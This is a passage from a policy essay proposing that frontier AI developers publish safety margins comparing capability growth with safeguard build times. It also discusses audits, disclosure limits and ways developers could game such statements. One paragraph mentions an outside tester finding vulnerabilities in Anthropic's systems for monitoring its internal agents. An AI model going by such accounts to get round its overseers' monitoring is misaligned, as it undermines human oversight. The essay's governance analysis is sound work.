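| Change since the last statement | Trigger moved from 8 hours to 4 |
| Last forecast and result | Expected 4 months for the latest doubling, took 3.8 |
| Withheld | Test questions, details of unfinished safeguards |
| Checked by | Outside auditor: test dates, past build times, arithmetic |
| Owner and next review | Chief safety officer, 1 April 2027 or within 30 days of any trigger |

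Readers can recalculate every margin from the second row and the paths, or use their own doubling time. For example, a 3-month doubling time gives a margin of 5 × 3 − 13 = +2.

The +0.4 margin on the accelerating path is not very reliable. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data allowed for an error of about 1.2 doublings in a model's current horizon, which is large enough to make the margin negative. A careful developer would write "about zero" and show the decimal only in the calculations.

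### Shared paths or the developer's own

AI has no equivalent of the 2°C scenario, the one case that the TCFD asked every company to test. No treaty specifies a pace of AI progress, and developers have no common measure of capability.

A shared set of paths could avoid the second problem by stating each path relative to the current pace. The four paths above become "half the current pace", "the current pace", "each doubling 20% shorter than the last" and "a year's progress at once". A developer can apply these to whatever measure it uses, and readers can see whether it has left out a path.

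The EU's AI Office is well placed to publish such a set, because the Code's signatories already send it their estimates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed how to produce these forecasts, including by combining companies' estimates into an industry view. A combined forecast would hide each company's figures from its rivals, but the office should publish the spread of estimates as well as the central estimate.

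The shared set would have the same weakness as the NGFS scenarios, since a mistake in it would affect every developer's statement. It would also go out of date much faster. The *AI 2027* forecasters revised their view of the pace of AI progress several times in ten months, so the set would need a new numbered version at least twice a year for statements to cite.

The same path also has different implications for different companies. A developer a year behind the leader can take warning when the leader crosses a threshold, but its own capabilities may be more likely to jump, because it can copy a method that took someone else years to find. Comparing margins between companies is also risky because their thresholds differ. A margin of +7 before a model can help an expert attacker is not the same as +7 before it can help a beginner.

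I think developers should use both the shared scenarios and their own breaking points. A rule could require the shared set, with at least one jump in it, and leave each developer to add its breaking points. A company can't easily choose flattering breaking points, because they follow from its trigger, testing interval and build time.

### What to keep back

One objection to publishing a negative margin is that attackers can learn from it how long a company's safeguards might be missing. This objection is stronger for a real gap than for a scenario. The −5 in the table describes a jump that hasn't happened, and the halt rule would keep the model out of use during the gap. If the jump happens, the developer can tell its regulator immediately and give the public the details once the safeguards are running.

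Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar division for information about internal models. The public would get high-level or redacted summaries, and trusted third parties and regulators would get the sensitive details through secure channels. Some facts, such as which family an internal model belongs to, could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay. They also take seriously the risk that disclosure could speed up the race, since rivals who see a company moving its computing power to internal research may feel they have to do the same.

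A published doubling time could have that effect. But readers mainly need to know whether the current doubling time is longer than the one at which the plan fails. The developer can publish the failure point, 2.6 months, and have an auditor confirm that the latest doubling took longer, without disclosing how long it took. If the developer wants to give a number, "between 3 and 5 months" is enough for a reader to work out that the steady margin lies between +2 and +12.

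The test questions should stay secret because models could train on them. Withholding the build time is much harder to justify. A rival could learn almost nothing from it about how to make a better model, and outsiders can't calculate a margin without it.

### Who checks the statement

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord at the White House that included a promise of outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation. In December, the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum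 internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The roadmap could supply the build time in the margin formula. But on its own, it would have the same gap as Anthropic's target dates, which the company didn't tie to a capability. An auditor who also asked for the trigger and the testing interval could work out the rest.

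Auditors can check most entries in the statement, though not which path the future will take. They can look up the longest gap between past tests, which may be longer than the four months the developer reports. They can also compare promised build times with actual ones. If the last three sets of safeguards took 8, 11 and 14 months, the average is 11, and using 11 instead of the promised 9 would change the margin on the accelerating path from +0.4 to −1.6 months. They can check whether any signpost reached its trigger point and, if so, whether its owner did what the statement promised.

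Outside testers can find vulnerabilities that a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new ones. This kind of testing would show whether a company's claim to be "ready" in its resilience statement is justified.

An audit's value depends on its terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern is still valid, because an auditor that helped design the safeguards would be assessing its own work. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand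 how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. The invented developer would need the evaluators for its tests and the assurance professionals for its dates, records and cash.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. A fixed template would help with scope. If the one-page table has a row for the jump path, an auditor who agrees to skip that path will leave a visible blank.

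### Statements that always pass

A developer can make its plan pass without changing the plan. With the original trigger, the accelerating path had a margin of −1.2 months because the developer allowed the full 4 months for detection. If it used the average delay of 2 months, the margin would be +0.8. It could also count time from public release instead of from the first internal version, count safeguards as ready when the code is finished, or describe the jump as implausible and drop it. Each choice would need only a sentence of explanation, and few readers would notice. The shared paths limit some of this, and the template limits more if it fixes the definitions, so that "detection delay" always means the longest gap between tests.

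Honest companies also have a reason not to publish negative margins. A developer that publishes a margin of −5 looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, and journalists would probably report the number without mentioning the halt rule. Common paths reduce this problem, because most plans would fail under a jump of three doublings and readers would soon expect a negative margin for that path. A row of large positive margins might then make them suspicious.

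Boilerplate is easier to spot in this kind of statement than in a climate report because the inputs should change from one statement to the next. That is why there are rows for what changed since the last statement and for the last forecast and its result. A developer that assumed 4 months in three consecutive statements while its models improved twice as fast would have to report the mismatch or leave the row empty.

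Developers could also report only on the dangers they can measure. Cyber attacks have a scale in hours, but most other thresholds don't, so a company might publish its margin for cyber attacks and omit the rest. In the statement, developers should list every threshold in their safety framework and, where there is no measure, say so and describe what would make them stop.
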